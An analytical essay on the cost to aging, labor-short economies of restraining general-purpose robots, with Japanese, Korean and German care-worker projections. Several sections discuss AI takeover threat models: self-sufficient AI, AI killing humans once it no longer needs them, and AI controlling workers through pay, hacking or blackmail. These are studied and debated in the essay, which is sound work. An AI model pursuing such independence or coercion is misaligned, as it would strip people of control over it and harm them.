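# What aging, labor-short economies would lose by restraining general-purpose robots

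## What restraint would cover and how its cost is counted

General-purpose robots are machines that their owners can switch between many different physical tasks by changing the software. Governments and employers in Japan, South Korea, Germany and China, where workforces are aging or shrinking, hope these robots will do work they can no longer find people to do. Some writers on AI risk distrust the robots because they think an AI system that needs people to build, power and repair its computers is easier to stop than one that commands robots. If they are right, there is a case for keeping the robots scarce, at least for a time, and countries short of workers would bear much of the loss.

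Suppose a care home in Tokyo needs ten full-time night staff and can find only seven. Its manager would welcome a robot that brings water, clears trays and answers call bells. Robotics restraint, meaning any deliberate policy that slows, caps or forbids the making or use of general-purpose robots for the sake of safety, could prevent her from getting one. The policy would be motivated by what other robots with similar software might one day do in power stations and chip plants, more than by any risk to her residents.

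Demographic pressure is severe in Japan. Euro.cz's *Když chybějí lidé, nastupují roboti* reports an OECD projection that the country's working-age population will fall by almost a third between 2023 and 2060. Infobae's *Japón planea operar 10 millones de robots con IA en 2040* (2026), which also reports the government's target of ten million workplace robots, cites the United Nations' medium projection that Japan will have 112.2 million people in 2040. That is 6.2 percent fewer than in 2030 and, according to Udinmwen's *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (2026), almost 11 million fewer than today. Half of them will be older than 54. People of 65 and over will make up 35.3 percent of the population and children under 15 another 10.4 percent, leaving about 61 million people aged 15 to 64. China's working-age population peaked in the first half of the 2010s and Korea's toward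 the end of that decade. In Germany, the large cohorts born in the 1950s and 1960s are now retiring, and the size of the workforce depends on immigration. A smaller population also needs fewer builders and shop clerks, so having fewer workers does not mean a shortage in every trade. Care is an exception, because the number of people who need it is rising while the number who could provide it is falling.

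### Which machines count

Whether a robot counts as general-purpose depends on how much work it takes to give it a new job. A welding arm in a car plant has enough joints to do other things, but engineers have bolted it down behind a fence, fitted a torch and programmed a path. They would have to repeat most of that to move it to different work, so it counts as a single-task machine. So do a lifting aid that only carries residents from bed to wheelchair and a bed sensor that only alerts staff when someone gets up. Self-driving vehicles are also single-task machines. Although they cope with a wide range of streets, they can only drive, as Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organization METR, says in a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

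Robot foundation models, large AI models trained on data from many robots and tasks and then adapted to new ones, have blurred this line. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit launched in 2026, describes a popular method for building them. Developers start with a model that already handles pictures and text. They reassign the least-used entries in its vocabulary to represent movements, then train it on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks by remote control. The finished model takes camera images and an instruction such as "unload the truck" and outputs motor commands. An ordinary factory arm running such a model becomes more general-purpose without any change to its hardware.

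For this reason, the shape of a robot's body is a poor guide to whether a restraint should cover it. *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates humanoid, industrial and autonomous mobile robots by their parts, which suits a study of supply chains. A safety rule that covered only humanoids would leave out adaptable robot arms, and it might cover a humanoid that can only perform a simple gesture, such as waving at customers.

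The D1, from the Tokyo startup Zeals, is a borderline case. According to Infobae, it is a wheeled indoor robot, 129 centimeters tall, with two arms that can each lift up to 5 kilograms, and prices start at 5 million yen (about $32,000). In late August 2026, a hospital in Nagoya tested it for guiding visitors and clearing tables in the dining room. Because the same hardware does different tasks, the D1 is general-purpose by the software test. But it cannot lift a patient and presumably cannot climb stairs, so a rule with thresholds for strength or mobility would probably exempt it. Using the software test instead would restrict more robots and therefore raise the economic cost of restraint.

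### What the machines can do in late 2026

In September 2026 a private care home in Tokyo's Bunkyo ward gave the D1 a first trial. The robot recognized spoken instructions and delivered objects. When it tried to pour a drink from a glass jug, its arm trembled, liquid spilled and repeated attempts failed. HK01's *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁* adds that the robot's responses lagged and that technicians at the trial conceded it was still far from practical use. The evidence is thin because that article and 凤凰网's *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (2026), a user-uploaded repost, both reproduce accounts from Chinese technology sites, and neither gives the number of attempts.

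Research results are better. Published success rates for robot foundation models are around 80 to 90 percent in controlled benchmarks, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. At that rate, a carer who gave a robot twenty tasks in a night would have to step in on two to four of them, and a real bedroom at night is harder than a benchmark. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for robot safety, report that models trained on large and varied robot datasets still fail on new manipulation tasks and do worse with unfamiliar objects and instructions. They cite a recent model, π0.5, as an exception because it has worked in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data.

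Independent reviewers have reached much the same judgment. CSET's *Physical AI* calls the gap between controlled demonstrations and millions of affordable, autonomous robots "enormous". Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) makes further progress conditional on good training data, and the Review also lists cost, inefficient energy use and safety as constraints on humanoids. Dexterity is expensive. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* cites a robot hand that costs €110,000, more than three times the starting price of a whole D1. Humanoids also still need people to repair them. Ghoshal (2026), in *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*, describes a van that the Japanese firm GMO planned to put on the road in September, with an engineer on board to repair broken humanoids on site.

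A buyer in late 2026 can reasonably expect a general-purpose robot to fetch and carry light things indoors, with a person nearby. That could change fast. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest manipulation models use roughly 1 percent of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields. The scarce input appears to be data, which robots produce as they work.

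### Forms of restraint

Restraint could take at least five forms. Some have a sponsor and others are hypothetical.

- A delay would bar robots from sale or use until a set date, or until makers had met some standard of safety. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* discusses halts of this kind for categories of AI work in general. A halt for robots is hypothetical. The nearest actual proposal is milder: Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, recommend mandatory testing and certification, which would slow makers down as a side effect.
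- A cap on numbers, e.g. a national quota of licenses, is hypothetical.
- Limits on capability do have a sponsor. Writing for the research organization RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, favor specialized designs and a ban on the riskiest combinations of abilities.
- Limits on place of use appeared in an earlier RAND working paper. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, the authors would usually allow a vacuuming robot in homes and offices but ban it from military command centers.
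- A required human operator would mean that a person had to steer each robot or approve what it does. As a way of keeping AI dependent on people, this is hypothetical. The EU's AI Act contains a weaker duty of oversight for high-risk systems, a class that includes most advanced robots, and Alt and colleagues see no good technical means of meeting it yet.

The motives behind these proposals differ from the motive in the care-home example. Vermeer and colleagues worry mostly about hostile states, criminals or rogue AI hijacking robots that are already in homes and streets. Those who stress that AI depends on people for physical work tend not to propose a policy. Coefficient Giving lists whether people could strengthen that dependence as a research topic, and the Physical AI Safety Institute wants more work on making robots safe but doesn't call for fewer of them. For now, keeping robots scarce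 so that AI stays dependent is more an inference from published arguments than a policy governments are considering. Its economic cost is still worth estimating, because people are likely to call for such a policy if the arguments gain support.

### Counting the loss

Restraint has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative given up. Here, that is the value robots would have added beyond other ways of meeting the same need. It is smaller than the value of all the work the robots would have done, often much smaller.

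In this example, which uses invented figures, the home lacks three night workers, measured in full-time equivalents (one is the work a full-time employee does in a year). Without general-purpose robots, higher pay would attract 0.9 of a worker, migrant carers would supply 0.6, and staff who put off retirement would supply 0.3. Bed sensors and lifting aids would save another 0.6. Together these cover 2.4 of the missing 3.0. If general-purpose robots became available, they could do the work of 1.5.

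| Full-time equivalents | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Work to cover | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Pay, migrants, later retirement, single-task machines | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| General-purpose robots | 0 | 1.5 |
| Work left undone | 0.6 | 0 |

Of the 1.5 full-time equivalents of work the robots do, only 0.6 is care that residents would otherwise have missed. The other 0.9 replaces help the home would have found anyway, so the gain there is only the difference in cost. If a full-time equivalent costs ¥5 million a year by other means and ¥4 million by robot, and the care is worth ¥6 million to residents, going without robots costs 0.6 × (6 − 4) + 0.9 × (5 − 4) = ¥2.1 million a year. Multiplying all the robots' work by the going cost of labor would give 1.5 × 5 = ¥7.5 million, more than three times the actual loss.

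The result depends heavily on the alternatives. In a mountain town where the other routes yield only 1.0, all of the robots' 1.5 is care that residents would otherwise have gone without. Lee describes the opposite case in Cotra and Lee, where a simpler robot that is cheaper and easier to repair already does 90 percent of the job for most tasks, and a person need only set the box of parts beside it. In that case, a ban on general-purpose machines would cost very little. A national total must also account for where the extra carers come from. Hiring a carer away from a shop with higher pay moves the shortage from the home to the shop, whereas a migrant or a postponed retirement adds to the country's labor.

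The length of a restraint matters as much as the quantity it withholds. With future yen discounted at 3 percent a year, a permanent loss of ¥2.1 million a year has a present value of ¥70 million. A five-year delay, after which the home gets its robots, costs about ¥9.6 million, roughly a seventh as much. If the robots start out poor and improve slowly, and the delay pushes the whole path of improvement back five years, the loss before discounting is still five years of the eventual full benefit, because every later stage also arrives five years late.

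A delay can cause permanent losses. A 90-year-old care home resident cannot get back missed years of care, and a home that closes may not reopen. If robots learn mainly by working, a ban on their use also slows their improvement, so its effects could continue after it ends. But Alt and colleagues argue that reliance on robots is very hard to reverse once people have redesigned workplaces around the machines and lost the skills to do without them. Waiting therefore preserves a choice that early adoption may remove.

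The losses from any delay depend on when the robots would have become useful. Informed people differ by decades on the related question of when AI will become self-sufficient, by which Cotra means AI joined to robots, mines, factories and power plants so that it could maintain and expand itself with no human work. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty. If robotics progresses as slowly as Lee expects, a restraint policy adopted now would deprive care homes of little for a long time, and would add little safety. If Cotra is right, both the losses and the safety benefit would come early, though not necessarily together. She describes self-sufficiency as a late milestone, so there may be years in which robots can work a night shift but cannot yet run a chip plant. During those years,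 restraint would keep useful robots out of care homes before the danger it is meant to prevent had arrived.

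## Why AI's need for human labor is thought to protect people

The case for restraint starts a long way from the care home, in the power stations, chip plants and halls of computers without which no AI system can run. It has four steps:

1. AI systems run on chips, electricity and buildings that people make, operate and repair.
2. An AI that killed or disabled those people would destroy its own support.
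3. Robots that could do the same work would remove that check.
4. Slowing such robots therefore gives researchers more time to make AI safe.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI needs people today. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that sustaining current AI systems takes tens of millions of workers, and Lee does not object. Lee has built an argument on this dependence. Readers commenting on his newsletter, Understanding AI, quote him as writing that a rogue AI would start without control of manpower, infrastructure or natural resources, and that few if any robots are dexterous enough to repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers. Cotra concludes that if AIs wiped out humanity before they could maintain themselves, they would not survive either.

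Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, says in a podcast interview (Kokotajlo and Rodriguez) that whoever controls all the AIs in the future will not need humans. Once that need is gone, he expects a superintelligent AI that controls a robot economy to kill people because, as Rodriguez summarizes his view, it could pursue its goals better without them, and not out of hatred.

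One of Lee's readers proposes a ban on robots that can do physical work only people can do now, and concedes that the economic cost would be huge. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has drafted a cap on robot numbers as part of *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, participating countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones and let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap would be 80 million robots, and a permit for one would cost around $200,000, about six times the starting price of the D1 robot from the Tokyo trial. The reviewer says the cap is meant to soften economic shocks and to make it harder to rebuild chip plants quickly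 if the deal collapsed. Neither purpose is the same as keeping AI dependent on people for its own sake.

### Self-sufficient AI

One way to test the argument is to ask, as Cotra (2026) does in *Self-sufficient AI*, whether AIs could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To avoid powering down, they would have to repair the grid, the chips and the buildings around them. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Later they would need substitutes for materials that ran short and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

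Whether AI passes this test depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. If people still build and maintain the power plants, an AI capable of running them with robots might fail because it lacks the robots. Restraint would work by keeping AI dependent on people in this way. But Cotra expects chip plants and AI companies to automate themselves as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay them by more than a couple of years. She seems to have had ordinary regulation in mind, and a deliberate international halt might last longer. Even so, anyone who hopes restraint would delay this by decades has to explain why she is wrong.

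Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years, while Lee sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never will. Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about whether robots' software or hardware is the main obstacle. Cotra suspects it is the software. Manufacturers already build humanoids by the thousand, so there would be robots ready to run better software. Lee thinks that robot hands are far behind human ones and that repair costs will be an even bigger problem. A robot with an elbow motor that fails every week is no use to a business, however good its software. He also points to Starship, whose simple sidewalk delivery robots worked well when he saw them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. He would allow another ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid prototype that matches people to 100 million affordable copies.

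Lee and Cotra also differ over tacit knowledge, the workers' know-how that manuals leave out. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that know-how because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her reply is plausible for chip plants, where a shortage of capacity makes automation valuable, but weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers upstream. For those suppliers, her argument relies on general-purpose robots doing the work that nobody automated separately.

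The number of people AI still needs may matter more for safety than the date when it needs none. Cotra worries about the point when a few thousand or a few hundred people would be enough, because a group that small could be made up of people who were coerced or who defected willingly. Lee thinks AI will need far more people than that for a long time, because the jobs robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine.

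People may not notice when AI stops needing their labor. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd tasks and no one knows how replaceable they are. In another post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three levels of automation for any industry. At "adequacy", machines could produce at least something without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. She thinks takeover would be trivial for an AI with supremacy in making chips and power, but a barely self-sufficient AI would be far short of that level. A restraint that began only after someone had demonstrated adequacy could easily start late, since companies have no commercial reason to test whether they can operate without any workers.

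### How fast robots could multiply

Once robots can build robots, their numbers could grow quickly. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide this growth into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, labels rough.

At first, AI directs human workers. They wear cameras and microphones, and software uses the recordings to advise each worker in real time and to reorganize whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Bringing average workers up to the level of the best would roughly double output. Running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it. People moving into manual work after AI had taken over their office jobs would double it again. The product, 2 × 3 × 2, is twelve, which they round to about ten.

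That figure is probably too high. Top firms presumably owe part of their lead to better workers and better machines, so the first two gains overlap. Advice through an earpiece also cannot give workers those better machines. But even a threefold rise would matter, because AI could cause it without general-purpose robots. It would also matter to aging economies, where former office workers looking for manual jobs would fill some of the vacancies that employers now hope to fill with robots.

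In the next stage, robots replace the workers, and speed is measured by how long it takes the number of robots to double. The most recent doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the future pace in two ways.

American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital. If all of that added value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time to a year or less.

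Their other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. The estimate rises to one or two years because new factories are slow and expensive to build. Cheap AI labor brings it down to about one year.

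Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time on the order of a year in their main text, but their appendix ends with "a few years".

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers, Binder (2026) bases a later estimate on much more detailed data, the input-output tables in which the US government records what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He calculates the fastest rate at which an economy with no human workers could reproduce its own machines, power supply and factories, using the production methods of 2017. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, since more factories would be useless without workers to staff them, but an economy that could manufacture its workers could reinvest nearly everything.

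| Estimate | What doubles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, main text | Robots, once they replace manual workers | About a year |
| Forethought, appendix | The same | A few years |
| Binder, fully automated economy | Physical output | About a year, or under two with construction delays |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | Physical output | 20 months |
| Binder, starting from today's economy | Total production | Several years |

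The two sources agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting the comparison of output with capital, and both take their American figures from the same federal agency. Both also assume AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies, so they offer little evidence against Lee's doubts about hands and repairs.

The starting number of robots matters as much as the doubling time. Makers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids by May 2025, according to Forethought. Reaching 100 million would take ten doublings, or ten years if each takes one year and thirty if each takes three. Binder expects a quicker start. He thinks robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, because investors would outbid other buyers for existing machine tools and builders. He also points out that an economy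 that still needed people for one task in twenty could grow twentyfold before it ran short of them. So AI's industrial base could become enormous while it still depended on people. In Davidson and Hadshar's final stage, microscopic machines take over and doubling times fall to days or weeks. Their evidence is that fruit flies breed that fast, which shows little more than that such growth is physically possible.

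### Whether dependence gives people control

An army depends on its soldiers and still commands them, and AI might likewise need millions of people and still control most of them through pay, persuasion or threats. A commenter on Understanding AI notes that anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. If the law kept AI from spending money, it could hack somebody's email and blackmail them. Another commenter points to warehouse staff, who pack whatever items the computer assigns without knowing what they are for. Cotra similarly concludes that AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks for them.

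Lee answers, in the same discussion, that people would notice. A company that wanted to build a killer-robot factory would need a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet its chief executive. It would have to recruit a large skilled workforce, and some of its workers would work out what they were making and report it. Building on a remote island would first require ports and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention.

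*Liberty by Design*, an essay on automation and political power, extends the point to governments and armies. Employees can refuse an illegal task, expose it or leave, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians. Alt and colleagues warn that automating an army would cut the number of people who must agree to a coup from thousands to a few.

The need for human labor protects people best when workers can see that a task is wrong. Engineers who keep a power station running have nothing to report, because the same electricity serves hospitals and homes. To cut off a dangerous AI, they would have to isolate its data centers or black out everyone else. They would also have less bargaining power if AI held the expertise. Lee accepts that AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes they would not tolerate it.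 In such a society, any able-bodied person could take a striker's place.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that mass displacement could turn labor movements in many countries against advanced AI, and that these movements could win an international ban on research on it. They think this requires a sudden shock, because gradual displacement lets governments buy off discontent and leaves workers blaming themselves. That shock might never come in an aging economy, because robots would often take jobs that no one had applied for.

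### Dangers that need no robots

Dependence on human labor deters only an AI that wants to keep running and understands what keeps it running. It does nothing to stop a person who uses AI to make a pathogen, or an AI that wrongly believes it can manage without people. An AI that pushed two governments toward nuclear war as a side effect of some other aim might never have considered its own survival.

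AI might also become self-sufficient using machines unlike conventional robots. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra describes superintelligent systems directing people and robots in biology laboratories to produce small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. If Cotra is right, keeping robots off farms would not help block this route, and overseeing laboratories would matter far more.

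### What a delay would buy

Extra years make people safer only if someone uses them to make AI safer. AI companies say they will redirect AI labor to safety research when their systems begin to speed up AI development, but according to Wilbin, who interviewed Cotra in October 2025, none has committed to a specific amount. A rule that covered only robots would not require them to commit to one.

Restraining robots might even leave the world worse off once the restraint ended. Sterri and Skjelbred say this of any ban on deploying AI. Research would continue, so the unused systems would become more capable and the temptation to lift the ban would grow. Once it was lifted, powerful systems would spread all at once, without the gradual testing that earlier use would have provided. The argument applies to robots because smarter AI could make the same machines multiply faster. Forethought puts the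 productivity gain at two to four times. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* argues the opposite about limits on computing power. Researchers would know more about making AI safe by the time growth resumed, and that knowledge might outweigh the greater speed of growth. Which effect is larger depends on how much safety research is done during the restraint.

The AI Futures Project deals with this by making its robot cap part of a wider agreement that slows AI research itself. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let both countries take the time they need to gain confidence in their systems. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast summary, the project gives the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15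 percent risk of total catastrophe if it does.

Delaying robots in one place could achieve nothing if they are built elsewhere. Binder argues that if one American state regulates robots out of use, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and that if the United States gives them up while China does not, China will end up with a vastly larger industrial base. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have an advantage in such a build-out even after losing the race to develop the AI. A joint cap would be hard to agree on. According to the reviewer, a per-capita limit would cut into China's lead in robots, and a limit based on existing numbers would be unacceptable to the US government.

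One of Lee's readers suggested that instead of a ban, an on-site operator should control up to ten repair robots, which would keep them affordable. The reader who had proposed the ban answered that it would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can check a robot for dexterous hands far more easily than for a hidden internet connection.

### When restraint outside AI's own supply chain would help

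Even with a worldwide rule and a serious safety program to make use of the delay, restraining robots in care, farming or construction would help only if their use there brought self-sufficient AI closer. The case is strongest for construction. Machines that can pour concrete and install wiring in an apartment block could presumably do much of the same work on a data center or a power plant, and Binder counts self-driving excavators and cranes among the main workers of an automated economy. He names construction, machining and assembly as the work that has to be automated, and says that whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters does not affect how fast such an economy grows. Care work seems similar to babysitting in this respect. Farming is closer to care than to construction, since an AI that no longer needed people would have no use for food.

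Care and farm robots could still contribute indirectly. Their sales would pay for factories that could later make other robots, and their work would produce the training data that developers lack. Restraint would matter here only if developers could not get similar data and scale from warehouses and car plants. They may be unable to get enough data there on handling soft, fragile or moving things, which is common in care and fruit picking but rare on an assembly line. Nobody has measured how much of that skill a robot would need to maintain a chip plant.

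Suppose restraint in these industries left the world with one million general-purpose robots instead of ten million when AI became able to run them without help. Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings, so restraint would have caused a delay of a little over three years if the number of robots doubled every year, or between six and seven years if it doubled every two. These figures are close to a maximum because they assume all nine million missing robots could build factories and more robots. Most care robots could not if they resembled the D1. The number of robots already in use would matter even less if AI could take over existing car plants and machine tools.

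The remaining reason to restrain care robots is that a narrower rule might not hold. If a country allowed robots in care homes but banned them from chip plants and power stations, owners might move them anyway, or a government under pressure might relax the ban. Alt and colleagues add that shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet spread across warehouses, hospitals and people's homes could require a visit to each site, which would slow any response. Vermeer and colleagues worry mainly about hijacking, which is a danger even if AI never becomes self-sufficient. But restraining care robots would preserve AI's dependence on people only if the robots were capable enough to work in AI's supply chain and too hard to keep out of it.

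## Projected shortages of care workers in Japan, Korea, Germany and China

How much a country loses by keeping robots out of care homes depends first on how many carers it will lack. Japan is expected to need 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. This increase is usually presented as the shortage. The US International Trade Administration's *Japan Healthcare Caregiving Technologies*, written for American exporters, describes it as "a projected shortage of 570,000 workers". But the figure doesn't take into account any forecast of how many care workers Japan will have in 2040.

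### From population to staff

To project a shortage of care workers, forecasters multiply the number of people in each age group by the share who need care. They add up the results, multiply the total by the number of staff per person in care, and subtract an estimate of how many workers will be available.

The need for care rises steeply with age. Japan's public long-term care insurance, which began in 2000, certifies people as needing help. Kumamoto Prefecture reports that 3.9 percent of its residents aged 65 to 74 are certified, 16.3 percent of those aged 75 to 84, and 60.1 percent of those aged 85 and over. The oldest group makes up only a fifth of the prefecture's residents aged 65 and over but 62 percent of the 109,730 who are certified. National need can therefore grow much faster than the number of pensioners. In figures that Japan's health ministry presented in 2025, the population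 aged 65 and over grows by only 9 percent between 2020 and 2040, but the growth is concentrated among people over 85.

In Japan, municipalities plan every three years how much of each care service they will provide, prefectures estimate the staff required, and the ministry adds up the results. "Need" in the Japanese figures therefore means the staff required for the services municipalities plan to offer. If a town planned fewer home visits because it didn't expect to find enough carers, the national figure would fall even though residents needed as much care as before.

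### Japan's 570,000

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022. In its current projections, *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について* (2024), the health ministry estimates that the country will need 2.40 million in fiscal 2026 and 2.72 million in fiscal 2040, about 570,000 more than it had in fiscal 2022.

The *Field Productivity Dashboard* from Japan's Digital Agency, a machine-translated English page with data updated in April 2026, gives a different figure for the 2022 workforce, about 2.4 million. This is almost certainly the ministry's figure for fiscal 2026, attached to the wrong year. A workforce of 2.4 million would leave a gap of 320,000, but the same page says Japan needs 570,000 new workers.

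All these figures count people, including part-timers. In full-time equivalents, the ministry expects the need for care workers to rise from 1.63 million to 2.06 million, an increase of 430,000. Full-time equivalents are better for comparison with robots, because robots replace hours of work.

In 2021 the ministry published a supply forecast for each prefecture. It assumed that carers would keep joining, leaving and returning at recent rates while the working-age population shrank, and it did not account for new policies. The prefectures' figures for 2040 add up to about 2.15 million, which rounds to the same number as the 2022 headcount. The 570,000 is therefore also a fair estimate of the national gap between need and supply, if the 2021 forecast still holds.

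The two methods can produce quite different local estimates. Shiga Prefecture expects to need 27,800 workers in 2040 and to have 18,800, a gap of 9,000. The gap would be about 7,250 if measured against its 2022 headcount. In the 2021 forecast, Tokyo would be about 72,000 workers short in 2040, while rural Kochi would have slightly more than it needed.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Three earlier forecasts looked ahead to fiscal 2025. The first was MHLW's *2025 年に向けた介護人材にかかる需給推計（確定値）について* (2015), MHLW being the health ministry.

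| Published | Workers needed in fiscal 2025 | Forecast supply | Shortfall against that supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.53 million | 2.15 million | 377,000 |
| 2018 | 2.45 million | 2.11 million | 337,000 |
| 2021 | 2.43 million | 2.21 million | about 220,000 |

Japan had 2.126 million care workers in fiscal 2023, according to The Japan News' *Nursing care workers in Japan fall to 2.13 million* (2025). That was 28,000 fewer than a year earlier and the first fall since the insurance scheme began. The ministry's latest count, for fiscal 2024, is also 2.126 million. To reach 2.72 million by 2040, Japan would have to add about 37,000 workers a year.

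The 2018 forecast of the supply of care workers looks very accurate, though some of that may be luck. The Japan Times reported at the time that the country would have about 2.11 million workers, or 86 percent of the number it needed. The ministry has since changed how it scales up its survey of care providers, and in its 2021 release it warns against comparing forecasts made before and after that change. The 2021 forecast, made with the new method, was about 80,000 too high if the workforce stayed flat in fiscal 2025.

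The forecasts of need were too high because fewer older people needed care than expected. A tally of prefectural data in The Japan Times (2018) put the number needing care in fiscal 2025 at about 7.7 million. By October 2025, the ministry had certified 7.354 million, about 4.5 percent fewer. Reducing the 2018 staffing forecast in the same proportion lowers it from 2.45 million workers to 2.34 million. This accounts for about a third of the predicted shortfall, some 110,000 workers. The remaining shortfall, a little over 200,000, was real in that municipalities had planned services for which nobody was hired.

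### What happened to the care nobody staffed

Despite a shortage on that scale, the queue for nursing homes got shorter. The health ministry found 206,000 people with moderate to severe needs on the waiting list for special nursing homes in April 2025, down from 253,000 three years earlier. The number waiting at home fell from 106,000 to 86,000. In Itabashi, a Tokyo ward, the average wait dropped from 8.8 months in fiscal 2019 to 4.1 in fiscal 2024, and annual admissions rose from 437 to 638.

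Closure counts are also less informative than the headlines suggest, because they leave out openings. The Japan News cites Tokyo Shoko Research's count of a record 784 care providers that went bankrupt, suspended operations or dissolved in 2024, two-thirds of which provided home help. But openings more than made up for the closures. MHLW's *令和６(2024)年「介護サービス施設・事業所調査」の結果を公表します* reports 37,264 offices providing home visits in October 2024, 359 more than a year before, and 73 more special nursing homes.

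The shortage is easier to see in home care. A consumer cooperative in Nagoya told The Japan News that it was sending carers half as often as clients wanted. *ARC Watching* (2025), a bulletin from the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, describes a ministry survey showing that home visits and the number of people receiving them had fallen in both cities and remote areas, mainly because of a lack of staff. Home-care employers had 14 openings for every applicant in fiscal 2023, when care workers earned over ¥60,000 a month less than the all-industry average.

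Nursing homes with enough beds can still be short of staff. In a late 2025 survey of Japan's special nursing homes, 64 percent said they lacked staff, down five percentage points from the previous survey, but the average shortfall had grown by 1.9 people, to 5.5 (溝川, 2026, *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について*).

Nationally, the number of care workers per 100 people certified as needing care fell from 30.9 in fiscal 2022 to 29.5 in fiscal 2024. Keeping the earlier ratio would have taken about 99,000 more workers than Japan had. Better-organized work or a larger share of people with mild needs may explain some of that gap, and relatives presumably provided some of the remaining care. Between the ministry's reports for September 2024 and October 2025, the number of certified people rose by 2.2 percent, while the combined number of users of home, community and residential services rose by 1.3 percent.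 The reports cover slightly different months and count some people twice, so this difference is only suggestive, but it fits a gradual decline in care per person better than a sudden collapse.

### Korea, Germany and China

Korea's shortage could be larger than Japan's, although Korea has less than half as many people. In March 2024 the Bank of Korea, the country's central bank, projected that the shortage of care workers would grow from 190,000 in 2022 to between 610,000 and 1.55 million in 2042 (The Asia Business Daily). At the upper end of that range, workers would meet only 30 percent of demand, according to The Korea Times' *Shortage of caregivers will lead to $57.6 bil. economic loss* (2024). That implies demand for about 2.2 million workers and a supply of fewer than 700,000. But the Bank's figures include babysitters and housekeepers, so they are a poor measure of elder care alone.

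A newer Korea Development Institute (KDI) study, *Eldercare workforce* (Kwon, 2026), covers only elder care and recommends both more foreign carers and more care robots. According to The Asia Business Daily, the institute expects demand in 2043 to be more than 2.4 times its 2023 level. The number of carers would peak at 806,000 in 2034. Maintaining today's level of service in 2043 would take another 990,000 workers, and seven in ten carers would be 60 or older by then. The Star's *South Korea may need foreign workers to fill 110,000 elderly care jobs* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for filling those jobs.

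Germany will need 2.15 million nursing and care workers in 2049, a third more than in 2019, and will be 280,000 to 690,000 short. These projections come from Destatis, the federal statistical office, and are summarized in *DPT25 Factsheet Pflege* (2025) from Deutscher Pflegerat, the national nursing council. *Der Pflegearbeitsmarkt im demografischen Wandel*, a paper on the method, explains that the forecasters compared demand with two supply scenarios, which imply a workforce of 1.87 million in the better case and 1.46 million in the worse. The shortage depends heavily on how many younger people replace those who retire, since over 40 percent of staff in care homes and home care were 50 or older in 2021, according to Loichinger. It also depends on immigration, as *Arbeitsmarktsituation in Pflegeberufen*, from the federal employment agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit), attributes all growth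 in nursing employment since 2022 to foreign nationals.

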